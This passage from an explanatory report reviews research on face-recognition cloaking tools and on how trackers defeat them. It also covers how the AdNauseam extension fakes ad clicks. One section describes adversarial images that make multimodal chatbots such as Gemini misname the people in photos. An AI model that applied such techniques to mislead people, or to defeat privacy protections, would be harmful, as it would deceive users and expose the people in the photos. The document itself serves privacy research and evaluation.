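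The researchers then took 265 other people from the collection and ran their photos through the public tools, which gave them correctly named clean and cloaked pictures of each person. They trained the extractor to match both versions to the same person, then discarded the part that outputs names, keeping the part that computes embeddings. They hoped the extractor would learn to ignore cloaks in general, including those of people it had never seen.

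With the new extractor, the error rate for cloaked users was no higher than for the average person. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the paper, gives a rate of 5 to 8 percent for everyone. The extractor also resisted cloaks on a second collection, with 150 celebrities, that was not used in training. In the two-dimensional example, the old extractor put Alice's cloaked photos at (10,0), far from her real face near (0,0). An extractor trained this way might put them at (1,0), which is 0.5 from the camera's picture at (0.5,0), while Bob's photo at (3,0) is 2.5 away.

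Zhao's objection fails here because the tracker makes its own cloaked photos, so it doesn't need to know which of the photos it has scraped are cloaked. His comparison with adversarial training is also misleading, because that method has to prepare a model for attackers who will adapt to the finished model, whereas users can't change the cloak on a photo that has already been copied.

A company may do some of this training by accident. Many people have both cloaked and clean pictures online under the same name, because they forgot to cloak some or a friend posted others. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that training on such pictures teaches a model to match them, even if the company has never heard of Fawkes.

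Something similar may have happened at Microsoft. In January 2021 Janssen and Carton, two students of security engineering, tested Fawkes 0.3.1 against Microsoft's Azure Face, one of the three services that the original version had defeated completely. They took 101 photos of one of themselves, cloaked 70, trained Azure on these along with photos of 40 other people, and tested it on the other 31. Azure identified all 31 at every level of cloaking, though its average confidence fell from 96.6 percent with no cloak to 79.3 percent with the strongest. The test covered only one face, and the students couldn't find out what level of confidence Azure normally requires.

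On 28 January the Fawkes team announced that Microsoft had made a significant change to Azure and seemed to have trained it against the released version of Fawkes. The team inferred this from its own experiments, and a general improvement in Azure could have produced much the same result. According to BGR, the team soon released a fix.

### Detecting cloaked photos

The tracker can also look for cloaks directly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small image classifier on clean and cloaked photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others. At the strongest setting of Fawkes, it had 99.8 percent precision (the share of flagged photos that were cloaked) and 99.8 percent recall (the share of cloaked photos that it flagged). The results for LowKey were the same. At Fawkes's faintest setting, recall was 98.4 percent.

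A detector trained only on photos cloaked with Fawkes also caught 99.8 percent of those cloaked with LowKey, but one trained only on LowKey photos caught 43.9 percent of Fawkes photos. An unfamiliar cloak may therefore escape detection until the tracker obtains the tool that makes it.

By itself, detection is less harmful to the user than retraining. If all of Alice's photos are cloaked and the tracker throws them out, it has no photo of her, which is what she wanted. Detection helps the tracker only if some of her photos are uncloaked, because it can then keep those and drop the rest.

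Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also warn that police might single out people who try to hide. The precision figure overstates how reliable the detector would be for this purpose, because half of the test photos were cloaked. At the error rates they measured, the detector wrongly flags about two clean photos in a thousand. If only one photo in a thousand on the web is cloaked, then out of a million photos the detector would flag 998 of the 1,000 cloaked ones and about 2,000 clean ones, so two thirds of the flagged photos would be clean. A company that only wants to clean up its gallery can ignore such mistakes, but they matter if an officer treats a flag as grounds for suspicion. Several flagged photos of the same person would be better evidence.

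### Waiting for a better extractor

A tracker may defeat cloaks just by upgrading its software, even if it knows nothing about them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues compared the original Fawkes, its major update of April 2021 (Fawkes 1.0) and LowKey by running cloaked photos through several extractors, none of them trained to resist cloaks.

| Extractor | Fawkes 0.3 | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
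| WebFace | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace, Celeb1M | Fails | Protects | Protects |
| MagFace (March 2021) | Fails | Fails | Protects |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The failures in the first column have little to do with the passage of time. Fawkes 0.3 computes its cloaks on WebFace, and they didn't transfer to any other extractor, including some several years older than Fawkes 0.3 itself. The other two columns are better evidence that waiting works. Fawkes 1.0 computes its cloaks on Celeb1M, where it protected users completely, and it transferred well to the other established extractors. But it failed against MagFace, which other researchers had published a month before the update. LowKey worked against MagFace and failed only against CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in January 2021, the same month as LowKey.

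Radiya-Dixit and colleagues knew of no face recognition system built on CLIP, so they made one. CLIP alone matched 83 percent of clean photos correctly, too few to be competitive, and it missed LowKey users in 29 percent of searches. Further training on faces raised its accuracy above 95 percent but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. They then blended the two models, with 60 percent of the weight on the retrained one. The blend recognised 92 percent of clean photos and misidentified LowKey users 16 percent of the time. LowKey still doubled the error rate, from 8 to 16 percent, but it gives very little protection to a user who is found in five searches out of six.

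A company might hesitate to accept lower accuracy for everyone to identify the few people who use cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoid this by combining two extractors. The system searches with MagFace, which is more accurate on ordinary photos, and uses the more robust extractor only if the best match is weak. An uncloaked photo of a cloak user will usually produce a weak match, because MagFace places her cloaked stored photos far from it. Fewer than 2 percent of uncloaked photos needed the second search, and the combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone. Users could respond by cloaking their photos to look like one another, which would produce strong matches with the wrong people, but the researchers expect that to fail too.

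To test how altered pictures hold up over a longer period, the researchers used ordinary photos instead of faces. They altered the photos to fool four well-known image networks from 2015, which had included the right object in their five guesses 93 percent of the time and now never did. Another network from December 2015 still got 36 percent right, and one from October 2020 got 86 percent, compared with 97 percent on unaltered pictures. Newer networks didn't always do better, and some from 2019 did worse than one from 2018. But a tracker can run the best extractor available on a user's old photos, and she has no say in which one it uses.

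Switching to a newer cloaking tool doesn't protect photos cloaked with an older one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked half of a user's photos with Fawkes 0.3 and half with Fawkes 1.0, then searched with Celeb1M. The error rate was 6 percent, compared with 100 percent when they used Fawkes 1.0 alone. The search returns the closest photo, and the photos cloaked with Fawkes 0.3 were still close to the user's real face. By April 2021 people had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times, and the photos they had cloaked with the original version remained recognizable.

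### One clean photo

In all but one of these experiments, every gallery photo of the user was cloaked. In the exception, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues left a single photo unaltered and found that this could cut the protection considerably.

In the two-dimensional example, a clean photo of Alice at (0,0) is only 0.5 from the camera's picture, while Bob's is 2.5 away, so the lookup returns Alice however many cloaked photos she has posted. A poor photo may do less harm. One that shows her from the side in bad light might land at (−2.5,0), which is 3 away, so Bob's would still be the closest. The number of clean photos therefore matters less than whether one of them resembles the camera's picture. But even a poor photo can be enough. Wenger and colleagues mention that Clearview once identified a person from a stored picture in which they appeared only as a faint reflection in a mirror.

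This is also the weak point in Zhao's hope that cloaked photos will come to outnumber old ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tracker could use only photos posted before the first cloaking tools came out in 2020. The tracker would need no detector or new extractor. Using only older photos would also defeat the Sybil accounts that Fawkes's designers proposed, in which a user cloaks a stranger's pictures to resemble her own face, because those accounts are all newer. The researchers conclude that even a perfect cloak would have come too late for most adults.

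The exceptions are people with no usable photos online from before 2020, such as those who were small children then or had always kept their faces off the web. Their protection still depends on whether a cloak can withstand later feature extractors.

### Limits of the experiments, and the Fawkes team's reply

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were in some ways easier for the tracker than real life. They used tidy collections of celebrity photos, let only one person cloak at a time, and searched tiny galleries. An extractor that can pick a cloaked Alice out of 530 people might not be able to pick her out of the billions of photos that Clearview holds, many of which show people who look like her.

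Other choices in the test favoured the user. The tracker had to rank the right name first, whereas a police officer might be content with a list of 50 candidates. The photos were already cropped and straightened, so the cloaks didn't have to survive whatever processing a company applies. A company could also use an old uncloaked photo, which doesn't require undoing the cloaks.

The researchers identify a possible defence against a tracker that trains on the tool's output. If a tool made each user's cloaks depend on a secret random choice, learning to ignore one person's cloaks wouldn't help with another's. They describe this as an open problem, since no existing tool did it. It also wouldn't stop a tracker that waits for a better extractor, which may recognise cloaked faces without having been trained on any.

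The Fawkes team has conceded much of the argument. In their survey of late 2021, Wenger and colleagues write that no existing tool gives strong protection as face recognition evolves. They add that a tracker can attack a stored photo as often as it likes and needs to succeed only once, and that the tools' developers can't see how companies' private systems are adapting. Wenger wanted both technical tools and laws, but she had told Hill in 2020 that "no matter which approach you use, you lose", because tools lead to a game of cat and mouse and some people will break any law.

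One remaining argument on the team's side is that platforms could do the cloaking. Zhao suggested to Hill that Facebook could keep the real photos and show the world only cloaked ones, and a Facebook spokesman did not rule this out. Platform cloaking would cover pictures posted by friends, which individual users can't control. A platform could also replace its cloaked copies whenever a better cloak became available, though not the copies that trackers had already taken.

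The other argument is about cost. The Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, quotes Wenger and Shan as saying, "We're increasing the costs for an attacker." That is true, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues needed only 500 short steps to retrain their extractor, starting from one the Fawkes team had published. A company has to recompute its whole gallery when it changes extractors, which is expensive with billions of photos, but it would do this anyway to gain accuracy. The cost argument is stronger against a small operator who installs a free face recognition program and never updates it.

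ICLR Blogposts notes that the paper's reviewers were reluctant to consider the matter settled, and recommends technical tools as a stopgap while legislation catches up. A stopgap is useful to someone who needs to avoid identification for the next few weeks. It helps much less if being identified in three years would be just as harmful, because face recognition software may be able to identify the person in the same photo by then.

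### A false sense of security

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also argue that cloaking can leave people worse off than using no tool. Someone who might have kept their photos off the web posts them because they trust the cloak. When a later extractor can recognize faces despite the cloak, the tracker has photos it would never have had. Shan's advice that people with many clean photos online should post more cloaked ones makes this worse, because it gives the tracker even more photos.

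How often this happens is unknown. The charge depends on people posting photos they would otherwise have withheld, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues offer no user survey to show that they do. Someone who would have posted the photos anyway loses only some time and image quality. But some users seem to have expected too much. Wenger told The Chicago Maroon that press coverage had inflated expectations, and that people wrote to ask why Fawkes didn't solve all their problems.

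### Changing the face in front of the camera

With evasion, unlike cloaking, the tracker has to choose its model first, and Alice can then choose printed glasses that confuse it. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers who broke the cloaks, told The Chicago Maroon that a traveller who knows an airport uses face recognition can come with a better mask every year. Evasion also works for people who already have clean photos in the gallery, because it doesn't depend on the gallery.

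This advantage lasts only if the tracker acts on the picture at once and doesn't keep it. If the airport stores its footage, it can search it again with next year's extractor, which Alice's old glasses would then have to fool, just as an old cloak would. Trackers do keep such pictures. Wenger and colleagues report that US border authorities add photos taken of foreign travellers on arrival to a larger government database as reference images.

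*DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests altered photos posted online, rather than glasses, against a tracker who wants to find every picture of one person. The tracker starts with one labelled photo, clean or altered, and adds each new photo it recognises to the gallery. Altered photos of the same person tend to resemble one another, because the tools usually use the same second face to guide the changes to every picture, so each photo the tracker recognises helps it recognise the next. Clip2Protect, an otherwise strong method, protected fewer than 20 percent of photos against this tracker. Fan and colleagues did better by varying the changes from photo to photo, which suggests that someone who relies on glasses should also change them often.

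The wearer usually can't check whether the glasses work, and finds out that they have failed only if somebody stops her. Janssen and Carton write that the makers of such accessories need full access to the tracker's model, and that an update can make the accessories useless. The first claim is too strong, since Wenger and colleagues list several worn or projected designs that don't require such access, including printed glasses tested against the commercial service Face++.

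Disguises also attract attention. Artists have promoted dazzle makeup, bold stripes and blocks of colour, as a way to hide a face from software. But face recognition systems include camera operators and police officers as well as algorithms, according to the online magazine Real Life, and the makeup leaves its wearer "hyper-visible to a cop". The magazine also asks whether people could go to work wearing it, and what happens when a system reports that it can't match a face. The danger is greatest for people whom the police already stop more often, who also have the most reason to want protection.

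Other methods are less conspicuous. Wenger and colleagues describe a Chinese artist who used a map of Beijing's street cameras to guide people past them, showing them how to turn their heads and bodies away. Real Life recommends an ordinary face mask, which attracts far less notice than makeup, but PimEyes usually recognised masked journalists in the New York Times test.

### Fawkes in 2026

People can still download Fawkes for Windows, Mac and Linux, as both BGR and DIY Photography's *This Free App Protects Your Face From Facial Recognition* (2026) report. Its developers last updated it in May 2022, and it has no phone version, so users have to move each picture to a computer before posting it.

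Fawkes has not been updated for about four years, a long time for a tool that had to be revised within a year of its release. Version 1.0 failed against MagFace in 2021, and no experiment since then gives reason to expect it to do better against the extractors of 2026. BGR considers its effect on current AI tools unclear, and suggests that users upload an original photo and its cloaked version to a chatbot and ask whether they show the same person. A yes is a bad sign, but a no applies only to that chatbot on that day and does not show whether the cloak works against the extractor that Clearview uses or the one it will use next.

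## What must a photo cloak survive, and which designs come closest?

A photo cloak has to fool a recognition model that its user has never seen. Before the photo reaches that model, a platform may compress it, and the tracker crops it to the face and resizes it. Any of these steps can destroy the changes the cloak made to the image. The cloak also has to work on every picture the person posts, some of which will now reach chatbots that answer questions about images. Since 2025 researchers have designed cloaks for each of these conditions, but none of the leading designs meets all of them, and none has been tested against the kind of retrained tracker that defeated Fawkes and LowKey.

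### An unknown recognition model

Commercial services are a hard test of whether a cloak transfers. In *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried several methods on the Amazon and Face++ services. They altered faces from two public collections and counted a picture as protected if the service no longer matched it with its original.

| Method | What it does to the face | Amazon | Face++ |
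|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes (2020) | Faint pixel changes | 17–19% | 2–3% |
| AMT-GAN (2022) | Digital make-up | 25–41% | 5–7% |
| PerceptFace (2025) | Redraws it as a similar-looking stranger | 100% | 99–99.5% |

The ranges cover the two collections. In 2020 Fawkes protected its test user completely on both services, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute such declines to updates by the companies. Some of the difference may come from the test, though, because two versions of one photo are easier to match than the different photos of the same person that the Fawkes team used.

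PerceptFace is the team's own method, and they built it because they think faint pixel changes give "a false sense of privacy". Besides the problems of updates and transfer, they point out that compression damages such changes. They also object that an ordinary cloak puts the limit on visible change, so the user gets whatever protection fits within it, which may be none. PerceptFace puts the limit on recognition instead:

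$$\max_{\hat{x}}\ S(\hat{x}, x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \cos\big(f(\hat{x}),\, f(x)\big) < s.$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $\hat{x}$ is the new one, and $S$ measures how alike the pictures look to a person. The cosine measures how alike their embeddings are and equals 1 when they point the same way. The method caps the similarity between embeddings at $s$ and, within that limit, keeps the new picture looking as much like the original as it can. In practice the designers train a network with penalties for breaking the limit, so some pictures may still exceed it.

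PerceptFace first separates the face's embedding from everything else in the picture, such as hair, pose and background. A small network replaces the embedding with a different one, and a generator draws a new face from the new embedding and the rest of the original picture. Because people notice changes to the eyes and mouth more than changes to the nose or skin, training penalizes them more heavily. As a side effect, some pictures have visibly enlarged noses.

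The argument for PerceptFace is that it removes some features from the picture, while a cloak only hides them, so a better extractor should only get better at reading the new face. Its protection rates on four research models fit this argument, at 91 to 99 percent compared with 0.2 to 58 percent for Fawkes. But its designers concede that a tracker with many pairs of original and altered photos could train a network to reverse the process. They recommend tightly controlling the tool and limiting how often people use it, but they have also published the code, so a tracker can make as many pairs as it likes.

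Friends must also be able to recognise the person in a cloaked photo. In a test of PerceptFace, 30 participants looked for a celebrity in sets of nine photos, one of which the tool had altered, and 513 of 564 valid answers included the altered photo. But the people were famous, and their hair and upper bodies were visible. The designers say the tool does not suit selfies or portraits, where the face takes up most of the picture. Many users would most want to protect those photos.

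### Cropping and resizing

A working face recognition system straightens the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions, crops it and shrinks it to a small square before computing an embedding. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, compared the evaluations of 13 protection methods. Of the methods published after 2021 whose evaluations they could read, none had been tested on straightened faces. Most had been tested on a shrunken copy of the whole photo, which a real tracker's model would never receive.

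Suppose a cloak adds 1 to every even pixel in a row and subtracts 1 from every odd one, and the shrinking step keeps only the even pixels. The shrunken row is brighter by 1 throughout. If the tracker's crop starts one pixel further along, shrinking keeps the odd pixels instead and the row is darker by 1, the opposite of what the designer intended. A cloak that adds 1 to eight consecutive pixels and subtracts 1 from the next eight comes through almost unchanged either way.

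Parlayıcı and colleagues altered 1,000 face photos with a standard method, which spreads fine changes over the whole picture, and with their own earlier method, which concentrates coarser changes on the face. They then ran the same files through the usual test and a realistic system. Protection fell from 54.8 percent in the usual test to 24.4 percent in the realistic system for the standard method, and from 92.9 to 86.0 percent for their own. Against three newer models that neither method had used to compute its changes, the standard method lost 90 to 98 percent of its protection, and their own lost 20 to 69 percent. In a separate test, shifting the shrinking step by about one pixel of the original photo reduced protection by up to 55.5 percentage points for the standard method and at most 3.5 for their own.

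They fix this by computing the cloak through the tracker's own steps. The program changes the embedding $f(A(x+\delta))$, where $A$ stands for straightening, cropping and shrinking, instead of the embedding of the shrunken whole photo. Face detectors differ by a few pixels in where they place the eyes and mouth, so the program also moves these points slightly at random at each step. In the realistic test, these changes raised protection from 24.4 to 74.6 percent for the standard method and from 86.0 to 98.2 percent for their own. The gains were between 24 and 58 points on a commercial service and the three newer models.

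This weakens one part of the case against pixel cloaks, because some of their failures on commercial services may come from poor design. LowKey already included these steps in 2021, and later designers dropped them. It doesn't answer the objection that companies will update their models. Like the PerceptFace team, Parlayıcı and colleagues mostly compared a picture with its own original. They also checked 142 people against other photos of themselves and found that the remedy still removed nearly all the loss.

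Oh, Park and Lee (2026), in *Unlearnable Faces*, dealt with the same problem for a different tracker, one that collects photos and trains its own model on them. Their method, LPID, gives each person's photos a faint pattern that makes that person very easy to tell apart. The tracker's model learns the pattern instead of the face. A street camera's picture has no pattern, so the model can only guess. To find the patterns, LPID solves

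$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\delta}\ \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(T(x_i + m_i\,\delta_i)),\ y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a practice model that names people, $y_i$ is the right name for photo $i$, and $L$ is the model's error. The mask $m_i$ confines the added pattern $\delta_i$ to the face, and $T$ crops and resizes the photo. The program alternates between adjusting the patterns to reduce the error and training the practice model on the result. Because the error is calculated after $T$ is applied, fine detail that resizing would remove doesn't help reduce it. As a result, 93 percent of the pattern's energy is in the coarse detail that survives, compared with 33 percent without $T$.

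The researchers pasted faces of 25 people onto background scenes and trained a tracker's model on them. With unprotected photos, the model identified the right person in 72.8 percent of clean test pictures. An earlier method of this kind, which had worked well without cropping, cut this only to 70.1 percent. LPID cut it to 6.8 percent, while guessing would give 4 percent. Across four network designs, accuracy with LPID was between 4.4 and 9.1 percent.

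However, the tracker in these tests starts with an untrained model and has photos of only 25 people, all of them protected. A face search company's extractor is already trained, so it doesn't need to learn from Alice's photos. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective image changes, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that prior training weakens traditional methods of this kind. LPID is therefore better suited to keeping photos out of a new model's training than to preventing a facial lookup.

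### Compression by platforms

Social media platforms usually recompress uploaded photos, which removes mostly fine detail. According to Oh and colleagues, typical JPEG quality settings are about 70 to 85 out of 100. At 85, the tracker's accuracy against LPID rose from 6.8 to 20.8 percent. That is still far below the 72.1 percent it reached without protection, but 85 is the mildest setting in that range.

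The most realistic test used PerceptFace. Researchers uploaded 20 altered photos to Facebook, Instagram, WeChat, QQ and the microblogging service Weibo, then downloaded them and ran them through face recognition from Amazon and Face++. Neither service matched any photo with its original. The sample is small, but the result is plausible because PerceptFace changes the shape of the face, which compression preserves. In a separate test, compression at quality 90 clearly weakened Fawkes and OPOM (which computes one pixel mask per person) but not AMT-GAN, which adds make-up.

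A tracker can go further than a platform and use software that rebuilds a clean face from a damaged one. Zhang and colleagues list such restoration and compression among the main ways to defeat pixel cloaks. Designers have responded by using coarser patterns, which are more likely to survive but easier to see.

### Every photo a person posts

If one mask worked on all of a person's photos, that person would be less likely to leave some uncloaked. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) presents FaceCloak, which makes such a mask from one picture.

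An image generator uses that picture to produce eight synthetic photos of the same person with different expressions, lighting and poses. The program then looks for one set of pixel changes, called a mask, that can be added to any of the eight to move the photo's embedding towards that of a very different face and away from that of the most similar stranger. It allows changes four times as large around the eyes, nose and mouth and in areas of fine texture, where people are less likely to notice them. To protect a new photo, the program only has to add the same mask.

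Yahn and colleagues tested FaceCloak on two collections of 500 people each, with at least 10,000 photos of strangers in the gallery. When the tracker looked only at the closest photo, the average protection rate against six recognition models was 85 to 88 percent on one collection and about 81 percent on the other. When it looked at the five closest, the rates fell to 79 to 83 percent and about 75 percent. The best of 11 earlier methods averaged about 80 percent and 66 percent for the closest photo, but the researchers took those figures from the earlier papers instead of running the methods themselves.

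These tests used the cloaked picture as the probe and kept the person's clean photos in the gallery, but when someone posts a cloaked selfie, the cloaked photo ends up in the gallery and the probe is a clean picture. Suppose Alice's clean photos are at (0,0), a cloaked one is at (2,0) and Bob's photo is at (3,0). With the cloaked photo as the probe, Bob is 1 away and Alice is 2 away, so the search returns Bob and the cloak has worked. With a clean street picture of Alice as the probe and her cloaked photo in the gallery, Alice is 2 away and Bob is 3 away, so the search returns Alice. FaceCloak's results therefore don't show how well it would protect a user from a face search company.

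A single mask can also make Alice's cloaked photos match one another, if it moves them all to about the same place. An investigator could then download her cloaked profile picture and use it as the probe to find the rest. In *Protego*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that earlier masks had this serious weakness and designed theirs to avoid it.

Protego tries to alter a person's photos so that their embeddings move away from one another as well as from those of the originals. For two photos whose embeddings have length 1 and cosine similarity $c$, it tries to increase $1-c^2$, which is 0.19 for very similar embeddings ($c=0.9$) and 1 for perpendicular ones ($c=0$). For more than two photos, it tries to increase the determinant of the table of all their similarities, which grows as the embeddings spread out in different directions. Protego stores the changes as a pattern on a flattened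 map of the person's face and bends the pattern to fit the pose and expression in each photo.

The researchers protected photos of 20 celebrities in a gallery of about 41,000. For a person with ten photos in the gallery, for example, they retrieved the ten photos closest to a probe and counted how many showed that person. Without protection, the share was 71.7 percent. It fell to about 1 percent or less when only the probe or only the gallery photos were protected, and to 18.1 percent when both were. A version of Protego without the step that spreads the photos out scored 78.5 percent, worse than no protection. FaceCloak steers all of a person's photos towards one distant face, so it may well have the same weakness, but its tests used only unprotected gallery photos of the user.

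Protego held up fairly well against models not used to compute its pattern. With both sides protected, the share fell from 98 to 34 percent for MagFace, the extractor that had defeated Fawkes 1.0, and from 82 to 20 percent for the older FaceNet. But an investigator needs only one correct match. At 34 percent, someone with ten photos online would have three or four of them among the ten closest matches.

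The tracker in these tests could also blur, compress or resize the photos, which made little difference. Retraining the model on protected photos might weaken Protego, as Wang, Yang and colleagues accept. Protego's code is public, so a tracker can make its own labelled examples for this, as researchers did with Fawkes and LowKey. Wang, Yang and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they call retraining impractical because someone would have to label the photos by hand.

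### Make-up and visible change

More visible changes usually protect better, but users may not accept them. Yahn and colleagues tried eight limits on the size of FaceCloak's changes, and the average protection rate rose from 67.0 percent at the strictest to 85.6 percent at the loosest. When the PerceptFace team asked 30 people to choose between altered pictures, they chose PerceptFace in 64.5 percent of answers, Fawkes in 27.2 percent, and AMT-GAN's make-up, which was often garish, in only 4.5 percent.

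Make-up methods change a face visibly but try to make the change look deliberate. Zhang and colleagues list 18 such methods, 17 of which can be designed without access to the model they are meant to fool. CLIP2Protect lets the user describe the desired look in words, and 3D-Adv Makeup fits the make-up to the shape of the face so that it works from different camera angles. Removing noise does little against these changes because they look like part of the face. The tracker can still switch to another recognition model or learn to spot the style. *Flux-Guard* (2026) notes that these methods transfer poorly to unknown models and that some of the styles are conspicuous.

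Their published success rates also need care. Ten of the 13 methods that Parlayıcı and colleagues examined use the same four cut-offs for deciding whether two faces match, and no paper explains where the numbers come from. The cut-offs should wrongly match 1 percent of strangers, but they wrongly match 2.3 to 5.4 percent when the test shrinks the whole photo. Make-up designers often measure how many photos match a chosen other person, and a loose cut-off inflates that number. The researchers reran two make-up methods and found that correcting the cut-offs lowered success from 30.2 to 14.1 percent for AMT-GAN and from 31.6 to 14.7 percent for DiffAM. DiffAM's own paper reports 75.8 percent, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference. These figures are not protection rates, because a photo that fails to match the chosen person may still hide its owner.

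People can also wear a pattern instead of adding it to a photo. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) searches for simple combinations of colour, shape and angle that people can reproduce on their own faces. The patterns sharply reduced every model's accuracy in simulation, and tests with real people were promising. Like printed glasses, this is evasion, so it does not protect photos already online.

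### Chatbots that answer questions about a photo

Multimodal models, such as those behind current chatbots, accept pictures as well as text and can be used to identify people. The changes that mislead face recognition can mislead them too. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers took photos of ten public figures and made nine altered versions of each, moving the embedding towards each of the other nine people. They asked four models who was in the picture. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to name the real person in 76 of the 90 cases and named the intended substitute in 20. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because these models refuse to identify people in pictures.

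The test used famous people, whom a model may recognise from its training. A private person is more likely to be found through clues in the picture or a web search. Zhang and colleagues point out that multimodal models can infer a person's location, activities and social circle even when face recognition fails. They add that agents, which also use search and other tools, can infer private information by combining weak clues. A cloak that covers only the face leaves a street sign or school uniform visible. Of the roughly 40 privacy methods in their survey, only five target multimodal models or agents. One of these, GeoShield, tries to stop a model from working out where a photo was taken.

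A picture that makes a model fail at every question protects privacy, but it also fails people who rely on such models, for example to describe photos. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) proposes changes that make sensitive questions fail while ordinary ones still work. CloakDiff, from *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026), aims to block private questions across different models and wordings, and lets authorised users recover the original photo exactly. Neither has a long enough record against commercial models, which keep changing, to show how long its protection lasts. People who upload photos to a chatbot themselves have a simpler option. *When Visual Privacy Protection Meets Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that removes private details such as the face and skin colour before the photo is uploaded,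 while trying to preserve the quality of the chatbot's answers.

### What people can use today

The trackers in these experiments could do very different things, and few of the methods have reached the public.

| Method | What the tracker did to counter it | What the public can get |
|---|---|---|
| Protego | Blurred, compressed and resized photos | Source code |
| FaceCloak | Added noise, blurred, compressed, changed brightness and contrast | Source code |
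| LPID | Compressed and blurred photos, trained four kinds of network | A published method |
| PerceptFace | Compressed photos and added noise | Source code and an online interface for programmers |
| Cloaks computed through the cropping step | Used a different face detector, compressed photos | Code promised for the measurements |

None of these trackers trained a model to undo the method, although the first four papers appeared at least four years after researchers had done this to Fawkes and LowKey. No one tested the new methods' photos against models released later, either. The closest evidence is that Fawkes and AMT-GAN performed poorly against the commercial services of 2025. Zhang and colleagues also find that most tests across the field assume a tracker that adapts little or not at all.

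Someone who can run research code could try Protego, FaceCloak or PerceptFace, but most other people would struggle. Yahn and colleagues say that computing a mask is too demanding for a typical home device, so a FaceCloak user would have to send one clean photo to a server. Protego protects a photo in about a tenth of a second, but that is on a high-end graphics card and after computing the person's pattern. Fawkes is the easiest of these tools to use because it has an ordinary desktop program, but it is also one of the least effective.

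## How does AdNauseam click ads?

AdNauseam clicks an ad by requesting the web address that the ad links to, as a browser does when a person clicks. The extension sends the request in the background, without opening a window, and discards the response. The false click only has to pass as genuine on the server that records it, while a photo cloak has to make a recognition model fail.

Howe and Nissenbaum built AdNauseam with Mushon Zer-Aviv and describe its design in *Engineering Privacy and Protest* (2017). They wanted it to protect users from profiling and malicious ads, let them protest against tracking, and show users how advertisers see them. Its four modules detect ads, extract their details, display them and visit their links.

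### From the page to the vault

Suppose Alice opens a news page that carries an ad for running shoes. The page makes her browser contact many other servers, and 40 to 50 percent of such requests typically go to advertising and ad-tracking services. AdNauseam's detection module checks each request against public lists of rules, such as EasyList, which volunteers maintain. A rule may specify a server, a type of file or a property of the part of the page where the ad will appear. The module applies the rules with code from uBlock Origin, an open-source ad blocker.

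Like other blockers, AdNauseam blocks requests that serve only to track people. Other blockers can also stop requests for visible ads, but AdNauseam has to let these through because it needs the ads' links. The browser downloads each ad, and the extension hides it and closes the gap on the page. On Mozilla's *AdNauseam* page in the Firefox add-on store, the developers advise people to disable other blockers, which may remove ads before AdNauseam can collect them.

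The extraction module checks that the hidden item is an ad. It then records the time, the ad's size, the address of its picture, the address it links to and the page it appeared on. Text ads on search engines are harder to collect because they arrive as part of the results page, so the developers wrote special rules for Google, Bing and a few others.

The module still misses many ads. In a reply in Mozilla's *Recensioni per AdNauseam*, a developer explains that it usually collects many ads from search engines but can't do the same on pages full of video ads. Search ads usually match what the person has just searched for, so if Alice looks up knee pain and AdNauseam clicks on an ad for knee braces beside the results, the false click confirms a real interest. *HARPO* (2021), a paper on a competing tool, makes the related criticism that AdNauseam clicks a random selection of ads without any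 model of how networks build profiles.

Alice can look through the collected ads in a display called the vault and sort them by date, subject or ad network. The vault also estimates how much her clicks have cost the networks, but it uses an assumed price per click, so the estimate isn't evidence that anybody paid. Users have been able to change that price since 2022, according to Mozilla's *AdNauseam version history*.

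The vault is a privacy risk because it stores the address of every page where the extension found an ad, which after a few months amounts to a partial browsing history. Howe and Nissenbaum noticed the problem while testing the export feature, so they encrypted the data and let users remove the page addresses before exporting it. The extension has no central server, so the developers never receive the data. AdNauseam's privacy policy acknowledges that other extensions, or a service such as Firefox Sync, could in theory read it. It adds that websites and trackers already collect the same information, which is fair, though each tracker has only part of what the vault stores in one place.

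### What each party receives

The visitation module now decides at random whether to click the shoe ad. If it does, it sends a request with the headers a browser would normally send, including the address of the page Alice was reading. An ad's link usually leads first to the ad network, which records the click and forwards the browser to the advertiser.

| Party | When the page loads | When AdNauseam clicks |
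|---|---|---|
| News site | An ordinary request for its page | Nothing directly, though the network may credit it with a click |
| Ad network | A request for the ad, showing which page Alice is on | A request for the ad's link, resembling a real click |
| Shoe company | Nothing, unless it delivers the ad itself | A request for its page, if the network forwards the click |

The click ends up in Alice's profile only if the request also carries something that identifies her browser, such as a cookie the network stored earlier or an identifier in the link. AdNauseam blocks the cookies that come back after a click, so the visit doesn't leave new identifiers on her computer.

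AdNauseam's clicks make it harder for the network to tell which ads interest Alice, but they don't hide which pages she reads. As the table shows, the network still receives a request for each visible ad. The developers overstate the effect when they write on AdNauseam's website that the clicks make tracking, targeting and surveillance "futile".

A false click can also reveal Alice to a company that would otherwise have no contact with her. Howe and Nissenbaum required that AdNauseam expose users less than an unmodified browser in every respect, and they report that their tests confirmed this. But if Alice never clicks ads herself, AdNauseam may send her internet address to the shoe company, which an unmodified browser wouldn't do.

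### What the false click leaves out

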